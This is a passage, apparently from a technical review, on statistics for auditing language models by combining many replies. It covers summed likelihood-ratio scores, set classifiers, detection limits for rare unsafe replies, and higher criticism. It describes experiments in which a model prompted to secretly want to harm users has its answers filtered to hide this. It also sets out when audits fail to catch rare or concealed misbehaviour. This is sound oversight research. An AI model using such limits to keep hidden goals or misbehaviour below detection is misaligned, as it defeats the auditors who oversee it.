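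In the earlier example with three kinds of reply, suppose the classifier has the right ratios for plain and harmful replies, but its ratio for evasive replies is too high by 1. The average error over safe replies is then 0.09 × 1 = 0.09. The table gives the gradient of the excess loss for each of the three ratios, with sets of ten.

| Reply | Error in the ratio | Gradient, single replies | Gradient, sets of ten |
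|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0.729 |
| Evasive | +1 | 0.027 | 0.100 |
| Harmful | 0 | 0 | 0.008 |

Single-reply training changes only the wrong ratio, whereas set training also changes the correct ratio for plain replies, seven times as fast as the wrong one, because safe models give so many plain replies. Later steps have to undo that change. The extra term also makes the loss much steeper in one direction, so ordinary gradient descent must take steps about a sixth as long to remain stable. In this example, it needs about six times as many steps to remove the error that shrinks most slowly.

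The extra term is useful because errors in the ratios compound when the ratios are multiplied. If a classifier's ratios are all 10% too high, the product for ten replies is 2.6 times the correct value. The set loss penalises this heavily, while the single-reply loss penalises it only slightly.

The argument holds only near the minimum, and only for set classifiers with the product form. Nachman and Thaler chose the loss in the argument because it keeps the algebra short, but their experiments used cross-entropy and Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. They expect corrections to be tied together in a similar way under other losses. Their explanation is plausible and agrees with the training curves, but the experiments do not separate this cause from the effects of other differences between the networks.

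### What the experiments leave open

In these experiments, all the events in every set came from the same class. Nachman and Thaler point out that finding the proportion of each class in a mixed set is a different problem. An audit for rare unsafe replies is closer to that problem.

The networks also differed in size and architecture, not only in training. In the jet experiment, the network that ignores order had more weights than the sorted list network, which may partly explain its better result. Nachman and Thaler likewise attribute some of the summed score's lead on the top quark to architecture, though they suspect most of it came from more efficient training. The restricted set classifier gives a cleaner comparison because it has to learn the same kind of function as a single-event classifier. The gap in that comparison was small for the jets and nearly absent for the normal distributions.

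They make one explicit exception, for cases where working with sets allows a much simpler model. Their example is *Parameter Inference from Event Ensembles and the Top-Quark Mass* (Flesher, Fraser and colleagues, 2020), which estimated the top quark's mass instead of choosing between two values. Flesher and colleagues sorted 30,000 events by mass and fitted a linear function to the sorted list. Linear regression on these lists worked better than on single events and was marginally the best of the four approaches they compared.

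This does not contradict the theory. A linear function of one event's mass, added up over the events, can only measure the average mass. A linear function of the sorted list of masses can weight the lightest, middle and heaviest events differently, so it can respond to the shape of the distribution as well as its average. A single-event classifier flexible enough to learn the likelihood ratio can also use the shape, but it is harder to train than a linear fit.

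### Later tests

The strongest evidence for training on sets comes from a case with extremely weak signals. Azaklı and Stelzer (2025), in *Approaching Maximal Information Extraction in Low-Signal Regimes via Multiple Instance Learning*, simulated collisions that produce a Higgs boson and looked for a small deviation from the standard theory. Several well-tuned classifiers had an AUC within 0.002 of 0.5 on single events. Networks that averaged the encodings of many events did better as the sets grew. Comparing one event with a set does not show which training is better, because summing single-event scores over a set could also raise the AUC. By the square-root formula, an AUC of 0.502 for one event would become 0.56 over 1,000 events if the summed score were exact.

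Their other experiment compares set sizes fairly because every row of the table below uses the same amount of data. They made each estimate of the deviation's size from 1,000 events, dividing the events into sets of various sizes and adding up the outputs. The Fisher information is the inverse of the estimate's variance, so doubling it is equivalent to doubling the number of events.

| Events per set | Fisher information from 1,000 events |
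|---|---|
| 1 | 218.8 |
| 10 | 275.0 |
| 50 | 291.5 |
| 125 | 304.9 |
| 250 | 287.7 |

Training on sets of 125 events gave 39% more information than training on single events. Azaklı and Stelzer explain the gain by how the networks' errors add up. A thousand events in sets of n need 1,000/n predictions, each with some error. If the variance of that error grows more slowly than n, the total error is smaller with larger sets.

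The size of the gain is uncertain. Each figure comes from 200 simulated experiments, so an inverse variance has a standard error of about 10%, and the differences between the larger sets may be noise. The single-event estimates were also off by 0.098 on average when the true value was zero, compared with 0.007 for sets of ten, and their likelihood curves were so uneven that Azaklı and Stelzer fitted them over a wider range. The network had to choose among 21 possible values of the deviation, which is harder to learn than a choice between two. Still, the experiment is a counterexample to any general rule that single-event training is better. When the ratio for one event is almost exactly 1, a network may fail to learn it accurately enough for the sum to work.

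In simulation-based inference, researchers estimate the parameters of a scientific model from simulated data because they cannot calculate the probabilities directly. The number of simulations a method needs matters there, and *Compositional Score Modeling for Simulation-Based Inference* (Geffner, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2022) compared methods using the same number of simulations. A network trained on sets of up to 30 observations uses about 15 simulations per training example. Training on single observations uses one simulation per example, but the method then has to add up many imperfect outputs.

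Geffner and colleagues also tried a compromise, in which the network reads small groups of observations and the method adds up the groups' results. They tested four tasks, including models of an epidemic and of predators and prey, with budgets from 1,000 to 30,000 simulations. Using groups of up to six usually worked better than the other methods, although training on single observations worked best when there were ten or fewer observations to combine. In a separate test with 22 observations, the best group size was often three or six. The networks estimated gradients of a probability distribution rather than likelihood ratios, so the best group size may well differ for an audit.

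New training sets are also easier to make in an audit. Geffner and colleagues need new simulations for each parameter value they train on, whereas an auditor with a fixed collection of labelled replies can regroup them into new sets without collecting more. Regrouping adds no new information, however. Azaklı and Stelzer regrouped their events before every pass through the data and found no meaningful effect, which they attributed to already having enough data.

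Adding up imperfect outputs can do less harm than it sounds. *Error analysis of a compositional score-based algorithm for simulation-based inference* (Touron, Cardoso and colleagues, 2025) studied a related method and found, in an example with normal distributions, that the error of the combined result levelled off as observations accumulated. However, that method rescales the sum by a factor that shrinks roughly as 1/n, which a summed log-likelihood ratio does not do.

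Recent guides still recommend training on single observations for IID data. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) advises learning likelihoods or likelihood ratios from single observations and combining them afterwards, unless the user has to analyse many different data sets quickly. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) adds that a set network is reliable only for the set sizes used in training, and that training becomes computationally impractical for sets of thousands or millions of events. A summed score works for any n without retraining, which helps an auditor who decides halfway through to send more queries.

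### When the whole set shares an unknown

Set training has a more fundamental advantage when the replies share something unknown to the auditor. Suppose the scores of safe models' replies follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Half of the unsafe models flatter their users, which raises the mean to +0.2, and the other half belittle them, which lowers it to −0.2. Each model's replies are IID.

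A single-reply classifier trained on the replies of all these models learns the ratio

Λ(x) = ½ exp(0.2x − 0.02) + ½ exp(−0.2x − 0.02).

This ratio is almost flat, rising slightly for very high and very low scores. A test that sums its logarithm over 300 replies, with α = 1%, detects only about 3% of unsafe models. A test that flags the model when its average score is far from zero in either direction detects 81%.

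The product rule fails here because the replies are independent only once the auditor knows which kind of unsafe model wrote them. If the first hundred scores are mostly high, the next one probably will be too. A set classifier can learn the better test easily, because its encoder only has to pass on the score, Φ(x) = x, and F only has to respond to large totals of either sign.

Heinrich, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2023) worked out in *Hierarchical Neural Simulation-Based Inference Over Event Ensembles* that this problem generally arises when unknowns are shared by the whole data set, which then has to be analysed as a whole. Unknowns that vary independently from event to event can be correctly averaged over separately for each event. In one experiment, they measured the strength of a narrow signal whose position was unknown, using 100 events at a time. A set network gave estimates about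 as precise as those from an exact calculation, and more precise than those from two common single-event summaries, one that assumed a fixed position and one that averaged over positions.

Single-reply training can still work if the auditor trains one classifier for each possibility. In the example, one classifier would compare flattering models with safe ones, and another belittling models with safe ones. If their summed scores are S₁ and S₂, the correct likelihood ratio for the whole set is ½ exp(S₁) + ½ exp(S₂). This method needs labelled examples of each kind, and the number of classifiers grows with the number of possibilities. A single classifier can instead take the unknowns as additional inputs, but Heinrich and colleagues note that particle-physics analyses often contain hundreds of unknowns, and the calculation after training then requires a great deal of computation. A set network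 needs no explicit list of the unknowns, provided that its training sets vary in the same ways as the models the auditor will test.

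## What the comparison shows on language-model replies

Nobody appears to have repeated Nachman and Thaler's comparison on language-model replies by training a single-reply classifier and a set classifier on the same labelled data. Two studies come close. Amram adds up single-reply scores to detect a hidden intention, and Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, adds them up to identify a model. Each study also tried a method that used the replies together, and adding up the scores worked better in both.

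### Scoring each reply under two descriptions

Amram used Olmo 3 7B, an open model available both as a base model, trained only to continue text, and as a chat model made from it. The chat model answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change, in two or three sentences each. In one condition, its system prompt (text placed before the user's message) contained the hidden instruction to want to harm the user and a statement that this situation offered no opportunity to do so. In another, it had only its default system message. It answered each dilemma four times in each condition.

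To remove overt signs of the secret instruction, a word filter then deleted answers containing words such as "harm", "secret" or "revenge". The chat model, acting as a judge, also deleted any answer that it found harmful or distinguishable from an ordinary assistant's. About 1,030 of the 1,200 answers survived in each condition. On separate prompts that made harm easy, the judge found 5.8% of answers harmful both with and without the secret instruction, so counting harmful replies would not have distinguished the two conditions.

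To score a reply x to a question q, the base model computes the probability of x as the continuation of a transcript that opens with a description of the assistant and then gives the question. The score is

log P(x | description A, q) − log P(x | description B, q).

In the secret-harm test, description A describes an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user but has no opportunity to do so and never reveals this desire. Description B describes an assistant that reads each message and writes a reply. The method needs no training or labelled examples. Amram adds the scores over 1, 10 or 30 replies to different questions. The total is the summed score S, with the base model's estimates in place of P1 and P0.

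This score reached an AUC of 0.94 with 30 replies. The prompted classifiers did far worse, with an AUC of 0.36 for Olmo itself and 0.48 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each was given both candidate system prompts and one question with its answer, and had to choose which prompt was used to produce the answer. Amram added up their log-odds over the replies in the same way, so the differences come from the quality of the single-reply scores.

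The quality of the score can matter more than the number of replies. The chat model's probabilities, computed with the real system prompts, give nearly the exact likelihood ratio. With a single reply, they reached an AUC of 0.97, while the base model's score reached 0.62. By the square-root formula, the base model's score would need about 38 replies to match one reply scored with the real prompts. An auditor may also not have the right base model. When the base model of a different family, Qwen2.5, scored the same Olmo answers, the AUC for 30 replies fell to 0.82.

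Amram also tried a joint method, in which the base model scored each reply with the other replies in its context. This did worse than scoring each reply alone and adding the scores. If the replies are independent once the system prompt is fixed, the others carry no information about the next one, so including them would not change exact probabilities. An untested explanation is that a real base model can pick up the assistant's style from the earlier replies under either description, so the description may matter less and the two probabilities may move closer together. The joint scorer also had no training for the task, so its failure is only weak evidence about trained set classifiers.

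### Checking the square-root formula

Amram ran similar tests with instructions to love owls, eagles or trains, and with a secret desire to become the user's closest friend. In some tests the model wrote sequences of numbers instead of text. In the comparison of owls with trains, the AUC for one number sequence was 0.62. Solving Φ(d/√2) = 0.62 gives a separation d of 0.43. For 30 independent sequences the separation is 0.43 × √30 = 2.37, which predicts an AUC of 0.95. The table gives the same calculation for the other comparisons.

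| Comparison | One reply | Formula, 30 replies | Measured, 30 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owls or trains, numbers | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |
| Owls or trains, text | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.96 ± 0.03 |
| Owls or eagles, numbers | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.84 ± 0.05 |
| Owls or eagles, text | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.82 ± 0.07 |
| Owls or no prompt, numbers | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.70 ± 0.06 |
| Secret harm or no prompt, text | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 ± 0.02 |
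| Secret harm or secret friend, text | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.88 ± 0.03 |

The agreement is good, but it is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. Each set of 30 was a random draw from a fixed pool of replies, and such draws behave almost like independent ones however the replies came about. Each class also had only one generator, so anything that raises all of the secretly harmful model's scores raises them equally in every set. This moves the average for that class and never appears as a correlation. The agreement does confirm that the scores are regular enough for the normal formula to work and that no handful of extreme replies dominates the sums.

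Each audit involves a new model, whose scores might run consistently higher or lower than those of another model with the same secret desire. If such differences made up 5% of the variance of single-reply scores, an AUC of 0.62 for one reply would rise to 0.86 for 30 replies, instead of 0.95. These differences can't be measured in an experiment with only one generator per class. Using a different question for each reply also excludes the similarity between repeated answers to the same question, which a real audit may contain.

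*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* tests more broadly how evidence accumulates across replies, using requests for random numbers and strings. It fits the decline in ranking error (one minus the AUC) on at most four replies, then uses the fit to predict the error for larger numbers of replies. Of 224 predictions, 68% were within a factor of two of the measured error, and overall they were slightly too low. The replies came from separate calls with a fixed prompt, so the conditions here also favoured independence between replies.

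### When adding makes a score worse

Let m be the average score of an unsafe model's replies minus the average for a safe model's. If m is positive, more replies improve the ranking, as with normal scores. If m is zero, the two models' summed scores have the same average at every n, and the AUC stays near 0.5 once the sums are roughly normal. If m is negative, more replies make the ranking worse.

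As a prompted classifier, Olmo had an AUC of 0.36 with 30 replies, which corresponds to about 0.47 with one reply. If this slight tendency to rank replies the wrong way were real, using 300 replies would lower the AUC to about 0.13. On number sequences from the owl-loving model and the model with no prompt, the two prompted classifiers had AUCs of 0.02 and 0.21 with 30 sequences.

With labelled examples, an auditor could reverse the sign of such a score and turn an AUC of 0.02 into 0.98, well above the base model's 0.70 on the same task. The 0.36 may be noise, in which case reversing it would gain nothing. When Amram shuffled the labels of the replies, the middle 90% of the base model's AUCs spanned about 0.04 for one reply and about 0.3 for 30, because combining replies enlarges the chance differences in a finite pool along with the real ones.

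If a score has exactly the same distribution for safe and unsafe models, no method of combining independent scores can tell the models apart. Lists of such scores also have the same distribution in both cases, so even a set classifier would do no better than chance unless it had the replies themselves as input. If only the averages are equal and the spreads differ, the auditor can still tell the models apart by using Cranmer and colleagues' method to convert scores into likelihood ratios.

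Adding also enlarges differences unrelated to safety. Amram replaced the description of secret harm with one of an assistant that has an unspecified hidden intention. With 30 replies, this still distinguished the secretly harmful model from the one with no prompt, with an AUC of 0.95. It did the same for the owl-loving model, with an AUC of 1.00, although nothing in the owl instruction was meant to stay hidden. When compared directly with the secretly harmful model, the owl-loving model almost always looked more like the one with a hidden intention. An auditor who relied on this score would flag a harmless model and become more confident with every query.

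A constant bias can hide a signal in the same way. Another test used each scorer to identify which of six system prompts had produced a set of answers. GPT-4.1 favoured "no prompt" on 91% of the answers, so its sums led to the same guess whichever prompt was the true one. The base model was right 50% of the time with ten answers and 56% with thirty, compared with 17% for random guessing. The chat model, scoring with the real prompts, identified every hidden intention from ten answers. The base model improved only slightly with twenty more answers, which suggests that its accuracy was limited by errors in its scores rather than by too few answers.

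All the models in these experiments had 7 billion parameters, and their hidden intentions came from system prompts. An intention learned in training may leave different or fainter traces.

### Identifying a model from one-word answers

Parikh asked 94 models 96 questions such as "Name a smell", each to be answered in one word, and collected eight answers per question from nearly every model. The questions went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Six of the eight answers formed the model's profile, and the other two were for testing. If a model gave a particular answer k times among N profiled answers to a question, its estimated probability of giving that answer again is

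(k + 0.1) / (N + 0.1·V),

where V is one more than the number of different answers that all the models gave. The 0.1 keeps the probability above zero for answers that the model has not yet given.

For each candidate model, Parikh adds the logarithms of these probabilities over the test answers, then picks the model with the highest total. The difference between two candidates' totals is an estimated log-likelihood ratio, so the method extends the summed score from two hypotheses to 94. The product rule requires only that the answers be independent and that each answer's ratio be the one for its own question, so it still applies when the distribution of answers differs between questions.

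Ten answers, one per question, identified the exact model 54.5% of the time, and forty did so 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing. Most test answers came from the same collection runs as the profiles, but 14 models tested on a later day were still identified 98% of the time when 31 questions were each asked twice. Adding a system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. This matters in practice because Parikh also found signs that some services add hidden text before the user's message.

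Parikh then compared the summed likelihood with two simpler scorers on the same test answers, using the 66 questions that every model had answered eight times. The first scorer comes from *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a study of how to recognise models from single-token answers. This scorer pools the answers to each question into a distribution and picks the model with the smallest average Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no answers. The second counts how many test answers match each model's most common answer.

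| Questions and answers | Summed likelihood | Distance between distributions | Favourite answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions, one answer each | 50% | 33% | 32% |
| 20 questions, one answer each | 77% | 52% | 55% |
| 40 questions, one answer each | 92% | 65% | 76% |
| 20 questions, two answers each | 89% | 72% | 68% |
| 40 questions, two answers each | 97% | 85% | 85% |

Parikh attributes the poor result for the distance to the difficulty of estimating a distribution from one or two answers. With one answer, the estimated distribution puts all its weight on a single word. If a candidate gave that word in a share r of its profiled answers, the distance works out as

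1 − ½(1 + r)·log₂(1 + r) + ½r·log₂ r.

This depends only on r, so when each question has one answer, the pooled distance is a sum of single-answer scores. It does worse because it weights the answers incorrectly.

In an invented example, model A answers "lavender" all six times it is asked for a smell, while model B answers "lavender" five times and "petrichor" once. Under the estimated probabilities, a new answer of "petrichor" is 1.1/0.1 = 11 times as likely to come from B as from A, and a new answer of "lavender" is 6.1/5.1, or about 1.2, times as likely to come from A as from B. If the two models differ in this way on many questions, one unusual answer outweighs thirteen usual ones.

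The distance gives the unusual answer much less weight. "Petrichor" is at a distance of 1 from A and 0.65 from B, and "lavender" is at 0 from A and 0.09 from B, so four usual answers are enough to outweigh one unusual answer. The scorer that uses favourite answers cannot distinguish A from B, because both have the same favourite. Rare answers are the most useful for telling similar models apart, and both simpler scorers give them too little weight or none.

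Another of Parikh's results agrees with this account. Raising the added constant from 0.1 to 1 reduces the factor for "petrichor" from 11 to 2, and lowered the accuracy of the summed likelihood from 92% to 87% with forty single answers. The distance also benefits from repeated answers. With forty answers in total, asking 20 questions twice instead of 40 once improved the distance's accuracy and slightly reduced that of the summed likelihood. The distance is a more reasonable choice for the shorter test in *One Token Is Enough*, which uses about 120 queries across eight combinations of task and language, or about 15 answers for each.

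### Classifiers that read many replies

Neither Amram nor Parikh trains a set classifier for rare unsafe behaviour, and no published study appears to train one for language-model replies and compare it with a summed score. In both studies the unsafe share is in effect 1, because every reply comes from the instructed model or from the model to be identified. The closest classifiers that read many replies were built for other purposes.

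*LLMmap* (2024) trains a network to identify a model from its answers to a set of crafted questions, reading all the question-answer pairs together. According to Parikh, it is over 95% accurate on 42 model versions with eight questions. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) applied the released network to a different task, finding the parent of each of 22 suspect models. The first guess was right for five models, and the true parent was among the first three guesses for eleven. The drop may reflect the harder task, but it also shows that a set network's accuracy on familiar models guarantees little about its accuracy elsewhere.

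*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* compares a trained single-reply classifier with a test that checks a group of replies against a group of reference replies. Both had to tell apart six Qwen3 models from strings of 16 random binary digits. With one reply, averaging the classifier's scores gave an AUC of about 0.99, while the group test gave 0.11. With eight replies, the gap had almost closed, with about 1.00 for the classifier and 0.993 for the group test. The classifier had the advantage of labelled replies from the candidate models, which the group test does not use.

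*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) trains its classifier on sets of answers. After the model makes a statement that may be a lie, it is asked a fixed list of unrelated yes/no questions, and a logistic regression uses all the answers to predict whether the statement was a lie. The regression adds up one learned weight for each "yes". If the answers are independent, the exact log-likelihood ratio has the same form, with a separate weight for each question, so the classifier can learn this summed score. It can also reduce the weights of questions whose answers tend to agree, which training on each question separately cannot do. However, the prediction applies to one statement, not to the model as a whole.

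*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) is the closest precedent for an audit of unsafe models. A Trojaned network behaves normally on most inputs but misbehaves when an input contains a secret trigger. The method trains a collection of "shadow" networks, some benign and some Trojaned, and then trains a classifier on their outputs to a set of queries, with one label per network. Randomly chosen queries may reveal little, because the two kinds of network behave alike on most inputs, so the method optimises the queries together with the classifier by following gradients back through the shadow networks. These gradients are easy to compute because the shadow networks sort inputs into classes and return numbers. An auditor of language models could not directly compute gradients through written replies sampled word by word, and would also have to produce a whole model for every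 training label.

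## When only a small share of replies is unsafe

In the experiments so far, every reply in a set came from the same source. But an unsafe model may misbehave in only one reply out of a thousand and answer normally otherwise.

From here on, let P1 be the distribution of the unsafe replies alone, and let r(x) = P1(x)/P0(x). Suppose each reply of an unsafe model is unsafe with probability ε, independently of the others, and its remaining replies follow P0 just as a safe model's do. Its replies then follow the mixture (1 − ε)·P0(x) + ε·P1(x). Dividing by P0(x) gives the likelihood ratio for one reply,

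Λ(x) = 1 − ε + ε·r(x),

so the best test adds up log(1 − ε + ε·r(x)) over the replies.

This score rises with r, so it ranks single replies in the same order as log r. It can still rank sets of replies differently, because the gaps between the replies' scores are different. A reply contributes about ε(r − 1) when ε·r is far below 1 and about log r − log(1/ε) when ε·r is far above 1, so it counts for little until r reaches roughly 1/ε. A single reply can lower the total by at most about ε, because even an unsafe model of this kind gives mostly ordinary replies.

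### One blatant reply among a thousand

Suppose replies are ordinary, borderline or blatant, with the invented probabilities below, and ε = 0.001.

| Reply | P0 | P1 | r | log r | log(1 − ε + εr) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.20 | −0.0009 |
| Borderline | 0.0999 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 1.39 | 0.0030 |
| Blatant | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 8.52 | 1.79 |

Replacing an ordinary reply with a borderline one raises the sum of log r by 3.6, while replacing it with a blatant one raises the sum by 10.7, about three times as much. With the correct score, the two increases are 0.0039 and 1.79, so the second is about 460 times the first.

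Among 1,000 replies, a safe model gives about 100 borderline ones, with a standard deviation of 9.5. Under log r, a blatant reply adds as much to the total as three extra borderline replies, so chance variation in the number of borderline replies can easily hide it. Under the correct score, 9.5 extra borderline replies add only 0.04, so a single blatant reply stands out.

The correct score here amounts to a count of blatant replies. The table shows the count's detection rate when the test flags models with at least one, four or six blatant replies, and the detection rate of the summed log r at the same false alarm rate.

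| Replies | False alarm rate | Correct score | Sum of log r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 45% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 1.9% | 85% | 7% |
| 15,500 | 0.5% | 90% | 4% |

The sum of log r is the right statistic for deciding whether *every* reply is unsafe. For this unsafe model, it averages −1,832 over 1,000 replies. Anyone who treated that sum as the model's log-likelihood ratio would wrongly conclude that the model was almost certainly safe.

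An auditor can reuse a single-reply classifier trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe replies. Its output c gives r = c/(1 − c), which goes into the formula above. The auditor could instead train a classifier on replies labelled by whether a safe or an unsafe model wrote them. As Nachman and Thaler note, a classifier trained on mixed samples learns the ratio of the mixtures, which rises with r. But with ε = 0.001, a thousand training replies from unsafe models would contain about one unsafe reply, so the classifier would have almost nothing to learn from.

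### How small a share an audit can detect

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* derives a limit for this kind of mixture. There, ε is the share of test questions that a model saw in training, but the mathematics is the same for unsafe replies. The limit depends on how far P1 is from P0, measured by the chi-square distance

ρ² = sum over x of P0(x)·(r(x) − 1)².

For a safe model, the likelihood ratio of one reply averages 1 and its square averages 1 + ε²ρ². For n independent replies, the square of the product therefore averages (1 + ε²ρ²)ⁿ. If this is close to 1, the likelihood ratio for the whole set nearly always stays close to 1, and the replies carry little evidence. Precisely, for any test whatever,

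detection rate ≤ α + ½·√((1 + ε²ρ²)ⁿ − 1).

When ερ√n is small, the last term is about half of ερ√n, so a test hardly does better than flagging models at random. The bound can be loose. In the example, where ρ is 50, the bound for 100 replies at α = 1% is 28%, while the best test detects about 6%.

The study also shows that a test can achieve this scaling. For a fixed ρ, a large n and a small ε, the best detection rate at α = 1% is about Φ(ερ√n − 2.33). This is the earlier formula for normal scores, with ερ√n replacing the separation d. Halving the unsafe share quadruples the number of queries needed for the same detection rate. With ρ = 1 and ε = 1%, an audit needs about 130,000 replies to detect 90% of unsafe models.

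A larger ρ reduces the number of replies needed, and ρ depends on how finely the auditor scores the replies. If the judge gives borderline and blatant replies the same label, ρ falls from 50 to 2.7, and detecting 90% of unsafe models at α = 1% takes about 1.8 million replies instead of 15,500. In the earlier example, where all of an unsafe model's replies followed P1, merging evasive and harmful replies made almost no difference. But when unsafe replies are rare, most of the evidence is in the replies that safe models almost never give, so the judge has to label those differently from the merely doubtful ones.

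No guarantee can depend on ε and n alone, because ρ is zero when unsafe replies look exactly like safe ones to the scorer.

If a test counts the replies that pass a cut-off, the number of queries it needs grows more slowly than 1/ε² when safe replies pass rarely enough. Suppose a safe reply passes with probability a and an unsafe one with probability q. Among n replies from an unsafe model, the unsafe ones add about nεq to the count, while the count of safe replies varies by about √(na). If a is large compared with ε, the test needs a number of queries proportional to a/(εq)² for the added count to exceed this variation. If a is far below ε, safe replies hardly ever pass, so a few passing unsafe replies are enough, and the number of queries needed is proportional to 1/(εq).

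*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* proves both rules for services that send a share ε of requests to a cheaper substitute model. In its experiments with commercial models, the number of queries needed for an AUC of 0.95 followed the 1/ε rule, at roughly 64, 32, 16 and 8 for shares of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. Detecting a change in only a model's sampling temperature followed the 1/ε² rule, because no single reply reveals the change. An audit for misbehaviour could fall under either rule. Instructions for making a weapon are probably rare enough among safe replies for the 1/ε rule to apply, but slightly biased advice probably is not.

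### Why equal AUCs can need different numbers of queries

Most auditors have a score f from some judge or classifier rather than the exact ratio r. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* defines the efficacy of such a score as

e = |average of f over unsafe replies − average of f over safe replies| / (standard deviation of f over safe replies).

If the test averages f over n replies, a share ε of unsafe replies moves that average by ε·e·√n standard deviations, where e is the efficacy of f. For α = 1% and a detection rate of 90%, the test needs about (3.61/(εe))² queries. Efficacy can't exceed ρ, and it equals ρ only when f is a linear function of r, so r itself is the best score to average when ε is very small. In the three-kinds example, r has an efficacy of 50 and log r has an efficacy of 6.

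An auditor can estimate efficacy from labelled replies before the audit, and should do so even when the AUC is known. Compare two classifiers that give only yes/no answers:

| | Marks unsafe replies | Marks safe replies | AUC | Efficacy | Queries needed at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 50.1% | 0.1% | 0.75 | 15.8 | 1,550 |
| Classifier B | 60% | 10% | 0.75 | 1.7 | 47,600 |

The last column is for α = 1% and a detection rate of 90%. Both classifiers have the same AUC, meaning they are equally likely to rank a random unsafe reply above a random safe one, and B catches more of the unsafe replies. But in the audit, 99% of an unsafe model's replies are still safe, and B wrongly marks a tenth of those as unsafe. The number of these false alarms varies enough to hide the few extra marks from unsafe replies. The AUC doesn't reflect this problem because it gives every false alarm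 rate equal weight.

The exact figures for classifier A come from counting the replies it marks. The efficacy formula gives 520 queries, which is far too few, because it assumes a normal distribution. Classifier A marks only about one safe reply in a thousand, and counts that small are far from normally distributed. The contamination study's planned audits fell short, possibly for the same reason.

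### The average, the largest score and the counts in between

An auditor who doesn't know r well enough to use the exact formula can choose among simpler rules. Suppose the scores of safe replies are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the scores of unsafe replies have the same distribution shifted up by μ. The table compares three rules on 1,000 replies at α = 1%. The middle rule flags the model if at least 16 scores exceed 2.4, compared with about eight expected from a safe model.

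| Unsafe share | Shift μ | Average | Count above 2.4 | Largest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 | 92% | 30% | 3% |
| 3% | 2 | 34% | 74% | 30% |
| 0.5% | 4 | 5% | 22% | 86% |

Averaging the scores works best when many replies are slightly unusual. If only a handful are extreme, it is better to use the largest score. Neither rule uses the evidence well in intermediate cases, where there is a moderate excess of fairly high scores.

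The right cut-off depends on ε and μ. Higher criticism avoids choosing one by comparing the number of extreme scores with the number expected by chance at every cut-off. *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) takes the name from the statistician John Tukey, who told students about a young psychologist who was proud of finding 11 significant results in 250 tests at the 5% level, fewer than the 12.5 expected by chance.

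To compute it, the auditor first gives each reply a p-value, the probability that a safe reply scores at least as high. If N(t) replies have p-values of t or less, the statistic is

HC = the maximum over t of (N(t) − nt) / √(nt(1 − t)),

where t usually runs up to one half. In the three-kinds example with 1,000 replies, one blatant reply gives a value of 2.8 at the strictest cut-off. At the looser cut-off, the auditor would need about 127 borderline or blatant replies, instead of the expected 100, to reach the same value.

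### The detection boundary for normal scores

Donoho and Jin compare the rules as n grows, with the unsafe share shrinking as ε = n^(−β) and the shift growing as μ = √(2s·log n). A larger β means rarer unsafe replies, and a larger s means more extreme ones. Building on earlier work by Yuri Ingster, they give the boundary above which the likelihood ratio test separates safe from unsafe models with vanishing error:

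- s > β − ½, for β between ½ and ¾;
- s > (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between ¾ and 1.

Below the boundary, every test fails. For 1,000 replies, β = ½ means that 3.2% are unsafe, and β = ¾ means that 0.56% are.

The first part of the boundary follows from how ερ√n grows with n. For normal scores ρ² = exp(μ²) − 1, so ρ grows as n^s and ερ√n as n^(½ − β + s), which increases only if s > β − ½. Most of ρ² comes from scores near 2μ, where unsafe replies are rare but safe ones are much rarer. Donoho and Jin likewise find that the most informative cut-off is 2μ, not μ. For larger s, 2μ exceeds √(2·log n), which is about the largest score among n safe replies. A set of n replies then rarely contains the scores that contribute most to ρ², so the second part of the boundary is stricter than the ερ√n limit.

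Higher criticism works everywhere above the boundary without needing β or s as inputs. A test based on the largest score requires s > (1 − √(1 − β))² for every β, so it matches the best test only when β ≥ ¾. The average fails when β > ½, because unsafe replies shift it by only εμ√n standard deviations, which shrinks towards zero. Donoho and Jin prove the same failure for Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values.

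*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) extends the comparison to regression, where the question is whether any of many variables affects an outcome. It replaces the average with the sum of squared scores, which can detect shifts in either direction. This test is essentially optimal for β up to ½. If only one of the n scores is shifted, the shift must be of the order of n^¼ for the sum of squares to detect it, but only about √(2·log n) for the largest score to do so. For 10,000 scores, these are roughly 10 and 4.3.

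Real scores are seldom normally distributed, and unsafe replies differ in how unsafe they look. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2018) derives the boundary for much more general distributions and shows that higher criticism still reaches it under mild conditions. When the shift varies from one unsafe reply to another, the boundary depends on the largest shifts rather than the average one. An auditor would therefore detect rare misbehaviour of varying severity mainly through its worst cases.

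These results describe the limit as the number of scores grows, and convergence is slow. Walther (2011), in *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures*, simulated higher criticism and the Berk–Jones statistic at points where the detection rates of both approach 1 in that limit. Even with a million scores, their detection rates were low over a wide range of β. The difference between the two tests was larger than the gain from using a hundred times as many scores. For audits of a few thousand replies, the boundary explains why the rules differ, but only simulation can show which is better.

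### Results on language-model text

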